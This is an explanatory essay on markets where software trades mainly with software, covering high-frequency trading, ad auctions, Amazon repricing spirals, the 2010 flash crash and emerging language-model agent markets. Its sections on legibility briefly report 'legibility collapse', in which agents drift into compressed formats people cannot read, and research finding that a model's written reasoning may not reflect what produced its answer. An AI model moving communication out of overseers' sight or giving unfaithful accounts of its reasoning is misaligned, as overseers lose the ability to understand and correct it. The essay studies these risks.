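# Markets Where Machines Deal Mainly with Machines, and the Loss of Human Legibility

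## Three markets run by machines, and what it means to follow them

In stock trading, online advertising and much of online retail, computer programs now make the individual decisions to buy, sell, bid or change a price, often in response to other programs. People still write the software, set its limits and own the gains and losses, but they no longer decide each transaction. In the fastest of these markets they could not, because a trade is over before anyone could notice the opportunity. The change is recent. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) recount in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* that people on trading floors and at desks handled most financial transactions into the early 2000s. They add that the move to electronic markets has, on the whole, made trading cheaper.

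It has also produced events that people struggled to follow, such as the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. The question of *legibility* is how far people can still understand and correct such markets. It now extends beyond finance and advertising, because companies are starting to let AI agents shop, book and negotiate for people.

### An order meets an order book

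A stock exchange keeps a live list, called the *order book*, of offers to buy and sell each stock it trades. The highest price offered by a buyer is the *bid*, the lowest price offered by a seller is the *ask*, and the gap between them is the *spread*. When two offers name the same price, the older one goes first. A trader in a hurry sends a *market order*, which executes at once at the best price available. A more patient trader sends a *limit order*, which names the worst price the trader will accept and waits in the book if nothing matches it. *A Deterministic Limit Order Book Simulator with Hawkes-Driven Order Flow* (2025) describes waiting orders as providing liquidity, the capacity to trade quickly without moving the price much, and market orders as removing it.

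*Empirical Limitations on High Frequency Trading Profitability* (2010) gives an example with Microsoft shares. The bid is $24.062 and the ask is $24.069 when an order arrives to buy 2,000 shares at up to $24.08. The exchange fills 1,700 shares by matching the order with every sell offer at $24.08 or below, starting with the cheapest. The buyer pays the prices already in the book, even when they are below the order's limit. In the example in *A String Model of Liquidity in Financial Markets* (2016), a buyer willing to pay $125 who meets a seller asking $120 pays $120. The other 300 Microsoft shares go into the book as an offer to buy at $24.08, which is now the highest bid, and the lowest remaining sell offer is at $24.09. A single order has moved both the bid and the ask, so every program watching the book has new prices to react to.

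All of this happens through a stream of short messages. Aquilina and his co-authors, who obtained the London Stock Exchange's messages for nine weeks of autumn 2015, report that they contain the sender's identifier, the share's symbol, the price, the quantity, whether to buy or sell, and the type of request, which may be a new order, a cancellation, a replacement, or an order that must trade immediately or lapse. The exchange's matching engine handles requests one at a time and reports the outcome to each party. In those weeks, the median reply left about 150 microseconds (millionths of a second) after the request came in.

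A sender can cancel an order at any time before it trades, and a lot of money depends on cancelling fast enough. A *market maker*, for example, continuously offers both to buy and to sell, and earns the spread. If the price of a related asset jumps, the market maker's offers are out of date, and it has to withdraw them before someone else trades against them. Its likely opponent is a high-frequency trading firm, whose programs profit from reacting within thousandths or millionths of a second. Trading floors had versions of the same first-come, first-served rule, but people applied it loosely, as a courtesy. The matching engine applies it exactly, so a few microseconds decide who gets the trade.

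### An advertising slot sold while a page loads

When someone opens a news page with an empty advertising space, the publisher sells that space, for that one viewing, while the page loads. The industry calls this real-time bidding. Publishers sell through software called a *supply-side platform*, and advertisers buy through a *demand-side platform*. According to the advertising-technology company FreeWheel, the supply-side platform or an exchange generates a "bid request", and demand-side platforms answer with bids. The selling side picks the winner, and the winning advertisement goes to the browser or app that started the process. Both sides can use OpenRTB, a common message format published by the industry body IAB Tech Lab (2020).

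The advertiser supplies the money but takes no part in the auction. Its staff set a budget, an intended audience and perhaps a maximum price beforehand, and the demand-side platform turns those settings into a bid for each slot. According to Index Exchange's *Understanding the Key Components of a Bid Request*, the platform bases the bid on factors such as the size of the advertisement, the type of content on the page, data about the audience and past performance. It must bid within a time limit. Adshares' *DSP integration (experimental)* describes one small platform where the default limit is 1,000 milliseconds and the auction is always "first price", meaning the winner pays what it bid.

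The exchange that runs an auction may not make the final choice, either. Smaato's *OpenRTB 2.5 Specifications* include a field for cases in which another party does. The usual case is *header bidding*, in which a publisher gathers offers from several exchanges before choosing among them. The winner of one auction then competes in another, run by different software under rules the bidder may not know. The money passes through a similar chain of intermediaries, some of whose fees have been invisible to the people at either end.

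### Repricing software, and an agent that shops

In an online shop, the seller posts a price and waits for a buyer, without an auction or order book. Repricing software sets this price automatically by looking up rivals' prices for the same product and applying a rule. Hern (2012), in *Robo-pricing gone wrong*, cites a Financial Times report that Amazon sellers could give such software a very simple rule, for example to stay $1 below their rivals. More elaborate programs looked for the price most likely to win a prominent position on the site. If the rival also uses repricing software, the new price triggers another change, and the two programs go on adjusting to each other until a limit or a person stops them.

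A *language-model agent* is a newer kind of participant. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a large language model running in a loop, in which it plans how to make progress on the task, acts with the tools available, observes the outcome, and repeats. Surrounding software, called the "harness", turns the model's text into actions such as a search or a payment, and feeds the results back to the model. The harness may also stop at set points to ask a person for approval. An agent told to find a hotel near a beach for under $200 a night might, from that one instruction, search several sites, discard the hotels without free rooms, compare the rest and book one.

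The hotel may have an agent as well. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes two people whose agents try to book the same accommodation for the same date through a third agent. One person cares most about the beach and the other about public transport. After bargaining, one agent gives up the room in return for a payment, which it can spend later on a request that matters more to its user. Each message in such a negotiation could be in plain English, and so easier to read than an exchange's message feed, but the rule behind the messages is harder to find. A repricing program that undercuts by $1 has a line of code that sets that rule. An agent's bargaining position comes from a trained model and a prompt, and Reid and his co-authors warn that small changes in a prompt's wording can alter what the model does.

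### When a market counts as machine-dominated

A market is *machine-dominated* when software takes most of the actions in it, in response to other software, with no person deciding each one. Whether a market qualifies depends partly on whether one counts messages or completed trades, because orders that a firm cancels before they trade are actions too. The message count better reflects how much a human observer would have to follow. The London data contain 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days, according to the summary in NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*. Reading one message a second without a break, a person would need about 70 years to read them all.

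In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012) use as their benchmark a chess grandmaster, who needs about 650 milliseconds just to realise that her king is in checkmate. Most people take about a second to notice a signal and physically act on it. The quickest reaction that Aquilina and his co-authors found in the London data was 29 microseconds, measured from the exchange's announcement of one event to the arrival of another firm's response. More than 22,000 such reactions would fit into 650 milliseconds.

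In the markets described above, programs respond to one another because one program's output is another's input. A trade changes the order book that other programs read, and a new price on a shop's page sets off a rival's repricing program. This is why *Human-machine social systems* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024) holds that the collective outcome cannot be deduced from the behaviour of humans alone or machines alone. A large share of orders and high speed are not enough to create this interaction. If a thousand programs each bought shares for a different pension fund, in fixed amounts on fixed dates, they could account for most of the orders and send them in microseconds, but nothing one program did would change what another did next.

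Johnson and his co-authors give a mathematical reason why a market might behave differently once people leave it. Their model has *N* traders, human or machine. Each holds a few strategies and uses whichever has worked best lately, judged against a memory of the last *m* price movements. There are 2^(m+1) distinct strategies. If strategies far outnumber traders, few traders use the same one at once, and typical price swings grow roughly with the square root of *N*. If traders outnumber strategies, many unintentionally use the same one, and the swings grow in proportion to *N*. With 1,000 traders and a memory of three movements, there are only 16 strategies, and the formula gives typical swings of at least 144 units, against about 32 if strategies were plentiful.

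Johnson and his co-authors argue that very fast programs have to be simple, so they have short memories and crowd into the same strategies. They distinguish a "mixed" phase, in which people have time to judge and override, from an "all-machine" phase at timescales below about a second. The evidence for this change is indirect, because they inferred it from the sizes of sudden price jumps and had no data on who was trading. They concede that ruling out other explanations may require such data. In their model, the large swings come from too few strategies for the number of traders, so slow programs that all worked alike would crowd too.

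### Following, reconstructing, explaining

A market's legibility is how far people can follow what is happening in it, reconstruct what happened, and explain why. In practice, people may be able to do one of these without the others. To *follow* a market is to understand events as they occur, soon enough to act on them. Nobody follows an order book message by message any longer, though people do watch summaries and alarms. Tomašev and his co-authors expect the same of agent markets. They argue that safeguards have to be in place beforehand because AI systems can make thousands of decisions in an instant.

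*Reconstruction* can still be possible in a market that people can no longer follow. A single clock stamped every London message to a tenth of a microsecond as the message entered or left the exchange's systems, so researchers could work out years later which of two requests had arrived first. Reconstructing events across venues is harder. Aquilina and his co-authors count 16 exchanges and more than 50 other venues trading the same shares in the United States, so a full account of a few bad minutes requires merging records from many clocks.

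*Explanation* requires more than knowing the sequence of events. Someone who can explain a price spiral can say which combination of rules produced it and what would have happened if one of them had been different. Prediction is the strict test of an explanation, because a story told afterwards can fit almost any record.

Other fields define legibility more narrowly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026; lead writers Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev) includes a companion report on AI agents that contrasts legibility with *auditability*. An agent is auditable if someone can reconstruct its actions, and legible if people can also understand its planning, choice of tools and intermediate reasoning. In robotics, legibility is how well a person can tell a robot's goal from a snippet of its movement, as *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (2025) explains.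 Both definitions fit a single machine with a task, but a market has no goal to discern, and its prices may be ones that no participant intended.

### The book that cost $23,698,655.93

In April 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen described such a price in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. A researcher in his laboratory had gone to Amazon for a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, Peter Lawrence's out-of-print 1992 book on developmental biology. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91 (Eisen 2011). The other new copy was $2,198,177.95, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*. The sellers of the new copies, profnath and bordeebook, were established businesses with thousands of customer ratings.

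Eisen reloaded the page the next day and found both copies at nearly $2.8 million. He kept watching and worked out the rules from the prices alone. Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its own to 1.270589 times profnath's. Retailers ordinarily undercut rivals slightly, but the markup was odder. Eisen could only guess that bordeebook had no copy and relied on its better ratings to attract an order, so it needed a margin to cover buying the book elsewhere.

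Each full round multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, so the price doubled in just under three rounds, or about three days. Eisen saw bordeebook's copy reach $3,536,675.57, and exactly eight more rounds at that rate give the peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. Anderson (2011), in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, found that the price had risen again to $237.19 by 23 April. No whole number of rounds under the old rules leads from $106.23 to that figure, so somebody may have changed a setting. Under the old rules, $134.97 would have passed $23 million again in about seven weeks.

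Whether such a pair of rules is stable depends only on the product of the two multipliers. Prices climb without limit if it is above one and sink if it is below one. Because profnath's multiplier was 0.9983, any markup by bordeebook of more than about 0.17% would make prices climb. Neither seller could have learned this from its own rule, but either could have learned it by looking at the page, where used copies were listed at $35.54, or from a price ceiling in the software. Eisen calls the missing safeguard a "built-in sanity check".

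The programs acted only once a day, and a person could have followed every step by hand. Eisen, an outsider, began doing so when both copies were priced at nearly $2.8 million, while the two firms with money at stake apparently did not look until the price had passed $23 million. So even a slow market can go unfollowed simply because nobody is watching, and automation gives its owners good reason to stop watching. It also helped Eisen that there were only two sellers in the loop. He remarks that the pattern might have been harder to work out with more.

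### Why open data and readable rules were not enough

The case helps distinguish legibility from properties that people often mistake for it. A market is *transparent* to the extent that outsiders can see its data. Amazon's prices were on a public web page, yet the spiral continued. *Explainability* is whether anyone can say why a single program produced a given output. Each seller's rule was one multiplication, which is about as explainable as software gets, but the rules together produced the spiral. With language-model agents, even a single agent may not be explainable. An agent can write out reasons for its choice, but the Singapore document cites research by Anthropic, an AI company, showing that a model's written reasoning does not always match what produced its answer.

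*Observability* means that somebody records the signals needed to work out what a system is doing. The London study shows how easily data that look complete can lack those signals. Ordinary order-book datasets list every order that enters the book, every cancellation and every trade, but they omit failed requests, such as an attempt to buy that came a few microseconds too late. Those failures are the only direct trace of a race between firms, so the ordinary data show the winners but not the losers. The exchange had records of the failures, but they were not public, so the market was observable to whoever held the records and not transparent to anyone else. Aquilina and his co-authors, two of whom worked at the UK's financial regulator, got the records through a legal request.

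If agents drift away from plain language, records may not help much either. Reid and his co-authors use the term "legibility collapse" for the possibility that agents dealing with one another repeatedly settle on compressed or specialised formats that people cannot interpret without special tools. This could happen without anyone intending it, since agents have reason enough to use a shorter message if it works. Even if the log of such an exchange were complete and public, a person might learn very little from reading it.

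In a 1984 book on high-risk technologies, the sociologist Charles Perrow named two properties that make such failures likely. A system has *interactive complexity* when its parts affect one another in ways its designers did not plan and its operators cannot readily see. *A discussion on the implementation of the Polar Code*, a paper on training ships' crews for ice navigation, notes in its summary of Perrow's ideas that these interactions are often related to feedback loops introduced to increase efficiency, which fairly describes repricing software. A system has *tight coupling* when each step follows the last so quickly and automatically that there is no slack to stop or improvise. Perrow thought serious accidents were bound to happen eventually in systems with both properties. Order books can have both, but the two booksellers had only the complexity, since a day passed between rounds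 and one manual correction brought the price down.

Perrow's argument also bears on where regulators look for causes. According to *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance*, financial regulators often assume that a market-wide disturbance can be traced directly to a single firm. They therefore require each firm to test its algorithms, respect order limits and be able to halt its own trading. A price ceiling, one such check, would have stopped either bookseller. But testing either program against a fixed rival price would have found nothing wrong. One program would have set its price slightly below its rival's, the other 27% above, and neither would have changed its price again.

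## Market data: how fast and how much machines trade

Exchanges record every trade, but many of their records do not show whether a person or a program sent the order. CME, the world's largest exchange company, does record this for futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. In *Automated Trading in Futures Markets*, Haynes and Roberts (2019) used these records to work out how much of CME's volume came from automated systems.

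| Futures on | Automated share, Nov 2014 – Oct 2016 | Automated share, Nov 2016 – Oct 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Currencies | 82.7% | 84.4% |
| Share indices | 71.6% | 73.7% |
| Interest rates | 66.8% | 71.2% |
| Metals | 54.1% | 67.6% |
| Energy | 57.5% | 66.5% |
| Farm products | 48.5% | 55.5% |

Every trade has two sides, so the latest currency figure implies that machines were on both sides of between 70% and 84% of the volume. Among the largest traders, automated systems often closed a position within a minute of opening it, while people usually held theirs much longer. Gizmodo's *The Vast Majority of All Futures Trading Is Now Automated* describes a separate study by the US futures regulator. The study covered eight groups of CME futures and found automated shares of at least 70% in all of them except livestock.

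The currency figure covers only futures. Most currency trading happens off exchanges, between banks and on private platforms, where no single record shows whether a person or a machine sent each order.

Estimates of how much share trading machines do depend heavily on definitions. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) cites a figure of 92% of US share volume in 2019. This includes everything traded by algorithms, even when a pension fund manager decides to buy a million shares and a program only splits the order into small pieces. For high-frequency trading (HFT), a narrower category, the paper collects estimates of 26% to 61% of US volume between 2006 and 2018, with a peak around the financial crisis. Markets Media's *How U.S. Liquidity Is Being Redefined* gives 45% for 2025, but that figure combines HFT firms with market makers. For Europe, WatersTechnology's *Four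 years of academic study on HFT yields complicated results* reports a range of 24% to 43%.

Small private investors accounted for 21% of US stock trading volume in 2025, about double their historical share, according to *Equities and Options Monthly Metrics February 2026* (2026) from SIFMA, a US securities industry association. These investors still decide what to buy, but software usually handles the order after that.

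### Price moves faster than a person can react

Johnson and colleagues built their model of crowded strategies to explain what they call ultrafast extreme events, in which a share's price ticks at least ten times in one direction without reversing and moves by more than 0.8%, all in under 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 such crashes and spikes. These occurred between January 2006 and February 2011, according to the University of Miami's release on the published paper, *Researchers find sudden rise of global ecology of interacting robots* (2013). They averaged about 14 per trading day across the market, and some lasted only 25 milliseconds.

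Johnson and his co-authors base their claim that people no longer influence prices at this speed on the sizes of the events. Over longer periods, price movements roughly follow a power law, becoming rarer by a constant factor each time their size doubles. Events lasting more than a second fitted this pattern well. As the researchers added shorter events, the fit broke down, at around 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 for spikes. They interpret these thresholds as the points where people become too slow to affect the price. They suggest that crashes have the lower threshold because most traders own shares and react to a fall as quickly as they can.

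They made that suggestion after seeing the result. Sample size is another reason for caution. Events of 100 to 200 milliseconds were about ten times as common as those of 900 to 1,000, so including shorter events enlarged the sample, and a larger sample makes any simple curve easier to reject. Johnson and his co-authors do report that other statistical measures show the same change.

### A routing rule, a large order or an empty book

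Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, trace most of these events to the Order Protection Rule. US shares trade on many exchanges at once, and the rule generally prevents an order from trading at a worse price than the best one displayed on another exchange. But it protects only the best price on each exchange, not the orders behind it. Suppose exchanges A and B both show a best bid of $100, and the next bid is $98 on A and $99.99 on B. A trader with a lot to sell can fill both $100 bids and send the rest to A, where it sells for $98 even though a buyer on B would have paid $99.99.

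An *intermarket sweep order* lets a trader trade across exchanges at full speed. The trader promises to send orders to every protected price, and in return each exchange fills its part without checking the others. On 7 October 2008, Goldman Sachs shares fell 1.6% in less than 400 milliseconds and immediately recovered. The fall consisted of 58 trades, and all but the first were marked as sweep orders.

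Golub and his co-authors examined 5,140 events from four volatile months in 2008 and 2010. Sweep orders started 68% of them, and exchanges' routing of ordinary orders started another 5%. The rest fitted neither pattern. Johnson and his co-authors had doubted that a regulation was to blame, because spikes were about as common as crashes and the rule they had in mind restricted only selling. That objection does not apply to the Order Protection Rule, which covers offers to buy and to sell. Even if routing explains the events, fast traders may still have been involved, because ordinary investors cannot send sweep orders. Golub and his co-authors think HFT firms probably sent them, though they could not identify the senders.

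A sudden crash or spike should move the price in many small steps if algorithms set one another off, and in a single jump if one large order caused it. *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* (Braun, Fiegen and colleagues, 2018) tested for such jumps in 5,529 events from 2007 and 2008. In 57% of crashes and 60% of spikes, a single order, which a person could have sent, moved the best price by at least 0.5%. The other 40% or so of events had no dominant order. The test was rough because the data had timestamps only to the second, and the researchers had to space the trades evenly within each second. Fewer than 40% of the prices fully recovered within 100 trades, so many of the price changes lasted.

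How far a large order moves the price depends on how many offers it meets. In 2008, Braun and his co-authors found 124 events in Goldman Sachs shares and nine in Apple's. Goldman's order book had many empty price levels, while Apple's was densely filled.

Henrichs and colleagues repeated the analysis with finer timestamps for 100 heavily traded US shares in each of two later years. They counted 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021, although 444 of the 2021 events happened in American Airlines shares on a single day, during a short squeeze, in which traders who had bet on falling prices rushed to buy. Most events came shortly after the main session opened at 9:30 or closed at 4:00, when traders cancel many orders and the order book is thin. The spread usually began to widen before the event started. They conclude that brief gaps in the order book probably caused many of the events, whoever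 was trading. Their data did not identify traders, so they could not tell who had cancelled the orders and left the gaps.

### Whether fast traders cushion a fall

Data that identify HFT firms allow a more direct test. Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues (2018), in *High frequency trading and extreme price movements*, found little evidence that HFT firms cause extreme moves. When a single share moved sharply, the firms on average supplied liquidity, for example by buying as others sold. When several shares moved sharply at once, they took more liquidity than they supplied. They therefore did not help to steady prices in the more dangerous case, when trouble was spreading from one share to others.

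In the crashes that Bellia, Christensen and colleagues (2020) studied in *High-Frequency Trading During Flash Crashes*, HFT firms took liquidity even when the exchange was paying them to provide it, and slower traders bought at the reduced price.

Researchers disagree partly because they identify the events differently. Brogaard and his co-authors took the most extreme 0.1% of price changes over ten-second intervals. If a crash lasts half a second, the interval also includes nine and a half seconds of other trading, so a firm that sold during the fall and bought afterwards could appear to have steadied the price. Desagre, Laly and Petitjean (2025), in *Revisiting the trading activity of high-frequency trading firms around ultra-fast flash events*, instead followed the sequence of price ticks to locate each event's start and end. They found no evidence that HFT firms set off the shocks, but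 the firms did make them worse by trading in the same direction. They also found that the choice of method strongly affected the result.

### Races visible only through failed orders

Fast trading also has a cost on ordinary days. Traders call it *sniping* when a firm trades against a market maker's out-of-date offer before the market maker can cancel it. Aquilina and colleagues used the failed requests in the London messages to identify the races to snipe or cancel. They measured each race's value by comparing the race price with the market price shortly afterwards.

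"Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading 'Arms Race'" found 537 races a day, or about one a minute, in the average share in the FTSE 100, an index of the UK's 100 largest listed companies. The winner's most common margin over the first loser was 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the winner's message arrived after the first loser's and won only because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers.

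Races made up about 22% of trading volume in these shares, or 44% if requests up to three milliseconds apart count as a race. The average race was worth only about £2, and about a fifth lost money when measured one second later. At 537 races a day in each company's shares, that still comes to around £1,000 a day per company. Six firms won 82% of the races and also accounted for 87% of the lost races, because they entered so many. They did most of the sniping, often against offers from other firms.

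Race profits came to 0.53 *basis points* (hundredths of one percent) of the trading that took place outside races, or £53 on every £1 million. The effective spread, the usual measure of what investors paid to trade immediately, was only a little over three basis points, so Aquilina and his co-authors estimate that ending the races would make trading 17% cheaper. They also estimate that about $5 billion a year is at stake in the world's stock markets, but that figure is much less certain because it extrapolates from nine weeks on one exchange to all the others.

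Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim explained in 2015 why firms race to trade first. In older theories of trading, market makers lose money to better-informed traders, but in a race everyone has the same information. If the price of a future on the S&P 500 share index jumps in Chicago, any firm can see that funds tracking the index are now mispriced. The exchange handles requests one at a time, so one firm comes first even if all of them react at the same instant.

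Suppose six equally fast firms see the jump, and one of them, a market maker, has an out-of-date offer in the book. It sends a cancellation, and the other five each send an order to take the offer. Each firm has a one-in-six chance of arriving first, so the market maker loses five times out of six. It covers the expected loss by charging everyone a wider spread. Faster equipment helps a firm only until its rivals buy the same, so all of them keep spending on speed. Budish, Cramton and Shim estimated that the trade between S&P 500 futures and one such fund was worth about $75 million a year. They blame the exchange's design, which processes orders continuously and one at a time, and would replace it with auctions that process orders in batches.

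### Cheaper trading, measured on average

Automation made trading cheaper. The best-known evidence comes from Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011), as summarised by Golub and colleagues. In 2003 the New York Stock Exchange began to publish its best prices automatically, which made it easier for programs to trade. Because the exchange made this change, the researchers could separate the effect of algorithms from that of market conditions that might have attracted them. Using message volume as a proxy, they found that more algorithmic trading narrowed spreads and made quoted prices more informative, especially for large companies.

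*Algorithmic Trading and Liquidity* (Mestel, Murg and Theissen, 2018) uses a direct measure of the algorithmic share of trading in each Austrian stock on each day over almost four and a half years. A higher share narrowed spreads but did not change how much traders offered to buy or sell at the best prices.

These findings are compatible with a costly speed race. Aquilina and colleagues point out that most of the fall in trading costs seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms competed over microseconds. The savings may have come from automation itself, and investors may gain little from the latest increases in speed.

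Averages can also hide brief failures. A 1.5-second event takes up about 0.006% of a 6.5-hour trading day, so even a violent one barely changes a daily average. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020), algorithmic trading has improved many measures of market quality in normal conditions, but some types of it may make periods of stress worse.

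Better data would settle some of these disputes. Ordinary US trade records omit failed requests, and Braun and colleagues noted in 2018 that those records did not flag algorithmic orders, as Xetra, a German exchange, does. Even the London messages identify the firm that sent a request but not which algorithm it used, and a firm may run many. A cancellation looks the same in the record whether a program withdrew a mispriced offer, reached a loss limit or malfunctioned.

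## Investigations of trading failures

After a serious failure, regulators can demand information that ordinary trade data leave out, including the names behind the orders, the instructions each program was following, and a firm's internal emails. They do this for events that have caused visible damage. The very fast crashes and spikes that Johnson and his co-authors counted are too numerous to investigate one by one. Investigations can therefore explain particular failures in detail, but they cannot show how often failures happen, and a typical failure may be quite different from a famous one.

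### Thirteen minutes on 6 May 2010

The flash crash began in the E-mini, a future on the S&P 500 share index that trades only on CME's electronic platform. Each contract was worth a little over $50,000. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures, and the SEC, which regulates share trading, investigated together. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes much of the agencies' final account. The times below come from that account and are in New York time.

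Markets were already unsettled that day. In *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), then a CFTC commissioner, blames worsening economic news from Europe. He adds that by mid-afternoon sellers were struggling to find buyers.

At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. It used a program that was set to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how long the sale would take.

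At first there were enough buyers, including HFT firms, other short-term traders, and investors who meant to keep the contracts. *Arbitrageurs*, who profit from price differences between related assets, bought E-minis while selling either the shares in the index or SPY, a fund that tracks it. Their trades spread the selling from the futures market to the share market.

By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts and the price was falling fast. HFT firms then sold about 2,000 of the contracts they had bought earlier, and the price fell further. At 2:45:28 buy orders in the order book totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the amount at the start of the day.

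At that moment an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading for five seconds. It halts trading when a chain of *stop orders*, which are instructions to sell once the price drops to a set level, would move the E-mini by more than 6 index points. Such chains form because each order that executes can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but nothing executed. The market reopened with an auction at 2:45:33, and the price steadied and soon began to rise. The timing suggests that the pause helped, but with only one such event nobody can tell whether the price was about to turn anyway.

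The pause applied only to futures. In many individual shares the worst disruption came afterwards, as small investors' stop orders reached a market with few buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices, such as a $40 share selling for $16 or less. By 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back where it had started. *The Microstructure of the 'Flash Crash'* (Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara, 2011) reports that the Dow Jones index of large US companies was down 998.5 points on the day at its lowest, and that about $1 trillion of market value disappeared for a few minutes.

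### How volume sped up the selling

The mutual fund's selling program used volume as its guide, and volume is a poor measure of how much people want to buy. If an HFT firm buys a contract and seconds later sells it to another HFT firm, two trades have taken place, but the contract still has no long-term owner. Researchers call this "hot potato" trading. According to Kyle's slides, *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, the burst of volume made the program sell faster, which probably made the temporary price fall larger.

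Over the three previous days, the E-mini averaged about 5,900 contracts a minute. Suppose all other trading stays at 6,000 a minute and the program sells 9% of the previous minute's volume, starting with 540 contracts. If each contract goes straight to a buyer who keeps it, total volume is 6,540 and the program sells 589 in the next minute. Its sales soon level off at 593. If each contract instead changes hands six times within the minute, including the original sale, the 540 contracts add 3,240 to the volume, so the program next sells 9% of 9,240, or 832.

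| Times each contract changes hands | Sold in minute 1 | Minute 2 | Minute 3 | Minute 4 | Minute 5 | Eventual level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 540 | 589 | 593 | 593 | 593 | 593 |
| 6 | 540 | 832 | 989 | 1,074 | 1,120 | 1,174 |
| 12 | 540 | 1,123 | 1,753 | 2,433 | 3,168 | None |

The tipping point comes when each contract changes hands about 11 times, because 9% of 11.1 is one. Beyond that point, every contract sold leads to the sale of more than one contract in the next minute. As with the two booksellers on Amazon, stability depends on the product of two numbers set by different firms. The mutual fund chose the 9%, and the other traders determined how often each contract changed hands.

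The program sold roughly 2,700 contracts a minute between 2:32 and 2:45. If it kept to its 9% of volume, total volume must have been about 30,000 a minute, five times the recent average. The feedback may not explain all of this volume, since the day was busy before the sale began. But at the average volume of the previous three days, the program would have taken well over two hours to sell 75,000 contracts.

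Fast selling cannot fully explain the crash, however. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* reports that regulators had noticed one firm that only sold between 2:32 and 2:51. If that was the mutual fund, as the timing suggests, it sold its last 40,000 contracts in about six minutes, more than twice as fast as before, while the price was recovering. The same program could sell into a rising market once buyers had returned, so an explanation of the crash must also account for their earlier absence.

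### What the high-frequency firms did

Kirilenko and his co-authors, several of whom had worked for the CFTC, had every E-mini transaction on 6 May and the three days before, with identifiers showing which of more than 15,000 accounts made each trade. They picked out the accounts that bought and sold all day while keeping only small positions. They classed the 16 busiest as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers. They sorted these accounts by their behaviour on the earlier days, so an account that behaved differently in the crash stayed in its group.

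The 16 accounts made up 34% of the trading volume on the earlier days and 29% on 6 May. Their combined net position never exceeded about 4,000 contracts, and that of the market makers never exceeded 1,500. The mutual fund wanted to sell 75,000. According to this explanation, the buyers ran out because the firms that usually stand between buyers and sellers hold only small positions for a short time, and somebody else then has to buy the contracts from them.

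The main finding is that the high-frequency traders did not change their pattern when prices fell. On ordinary days they tended to buy in the seconds when the price was rising and sell when it was falling, and they did the same on 6 May. Market makers normally traded the other way, but their pattern changed that day. This is evidence against the idea that the fastest programs malfunctioned or reacted abnormally. They may still have done harm, because selling into a falling market may do little damage on a normal day but a lot when nobody else is buying. Prices and positions also affect each other from second to second, so Kirilenko and colleagues do not claim to have shown which caused which.

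In the minutes before the crash, long-term sellers sold about 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. Another group of traders bought most of these extra contracts. They could probably hold more because many were arbitrageurs, who were selling shares as they bought futures.

### Links between markets

Arbitrage gives someone selling E-minis access to the buyers of shares. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, in a paper also titled *The Flash Crash*, argue that this connection broke. The mutual fund then had to rely on the few buyers left in the futures market.

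Their evidence is that prices for the same asset began to differ between trading venues just before the steepest part of the fall. Menkveld (2017) reports this for the E-mini and SPY, and for the 31 shares in the index that crashed most heavily. For the manufacturer 3M, the midpoint between bid and ask on one exchange moved well away from the midpoints on other exchanges right before the plunge. Yueshen adds in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that the shares whose prices diverged first were also the first to crash.

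When the gap was widest, a trader could have bought E-minis for over 1% less than buyers were offering for SPY. The gap lasted because arbitrageurs, who normally trade on such differences, were not doing so. Using data on the large seller's own trades, Menkveld and Yueshen estimate that poor prices cost the seller between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or roughly 2% to 6% of the order's value.

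This differs from the official account. The agencies say arbitrage spread the trouble to shares, while Menkveld and Yueshen say the fall was so deep because arbitrage was absent. Both may be right if arbitrageurs passed on the selling at first and then withdrew. But they may have withdrawn because prices were moving too fast to trade safely. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive", and Yueshen writes that the true cause of the crash is still not understood.

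### A warning that may have come too late

Easley and his co-authors argue that order flow grew more "toxic" for hours, even days, before the crash and drove market makers away. They call order flow toxic when it comes from better-informed traders, to whom market makers lose money. Their measure of toxicity, VPIN, divides trading into blocks of equal volume and estimates the imbalance between buying and selling in each, since heavy selling, for example, may mean that some of the sellers know something. By their calculation, VPIN reached the highest level in the E-mini's history at 2:30, two minutes before the mutual fund began to sell.

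*VPIN and the Flash Crash*, by Andersen and Bondarenko, recalculates VPIN and finds that it peaked after the crash, not before. According to *Reflecting on the VPIN Dispute* (Andersen and Bondarenko, 2013), one version of VPIN was higher at 2:30 than 98.5% of its past readings. However, the measure produces about 50 readings a day, and this version had gone higher on 26 earlier days, or 4.3% of the sample. A second version had exceeded its 2:30 level on 49 earlier days. An alarm set at those levels would have sounded many times without a crash.

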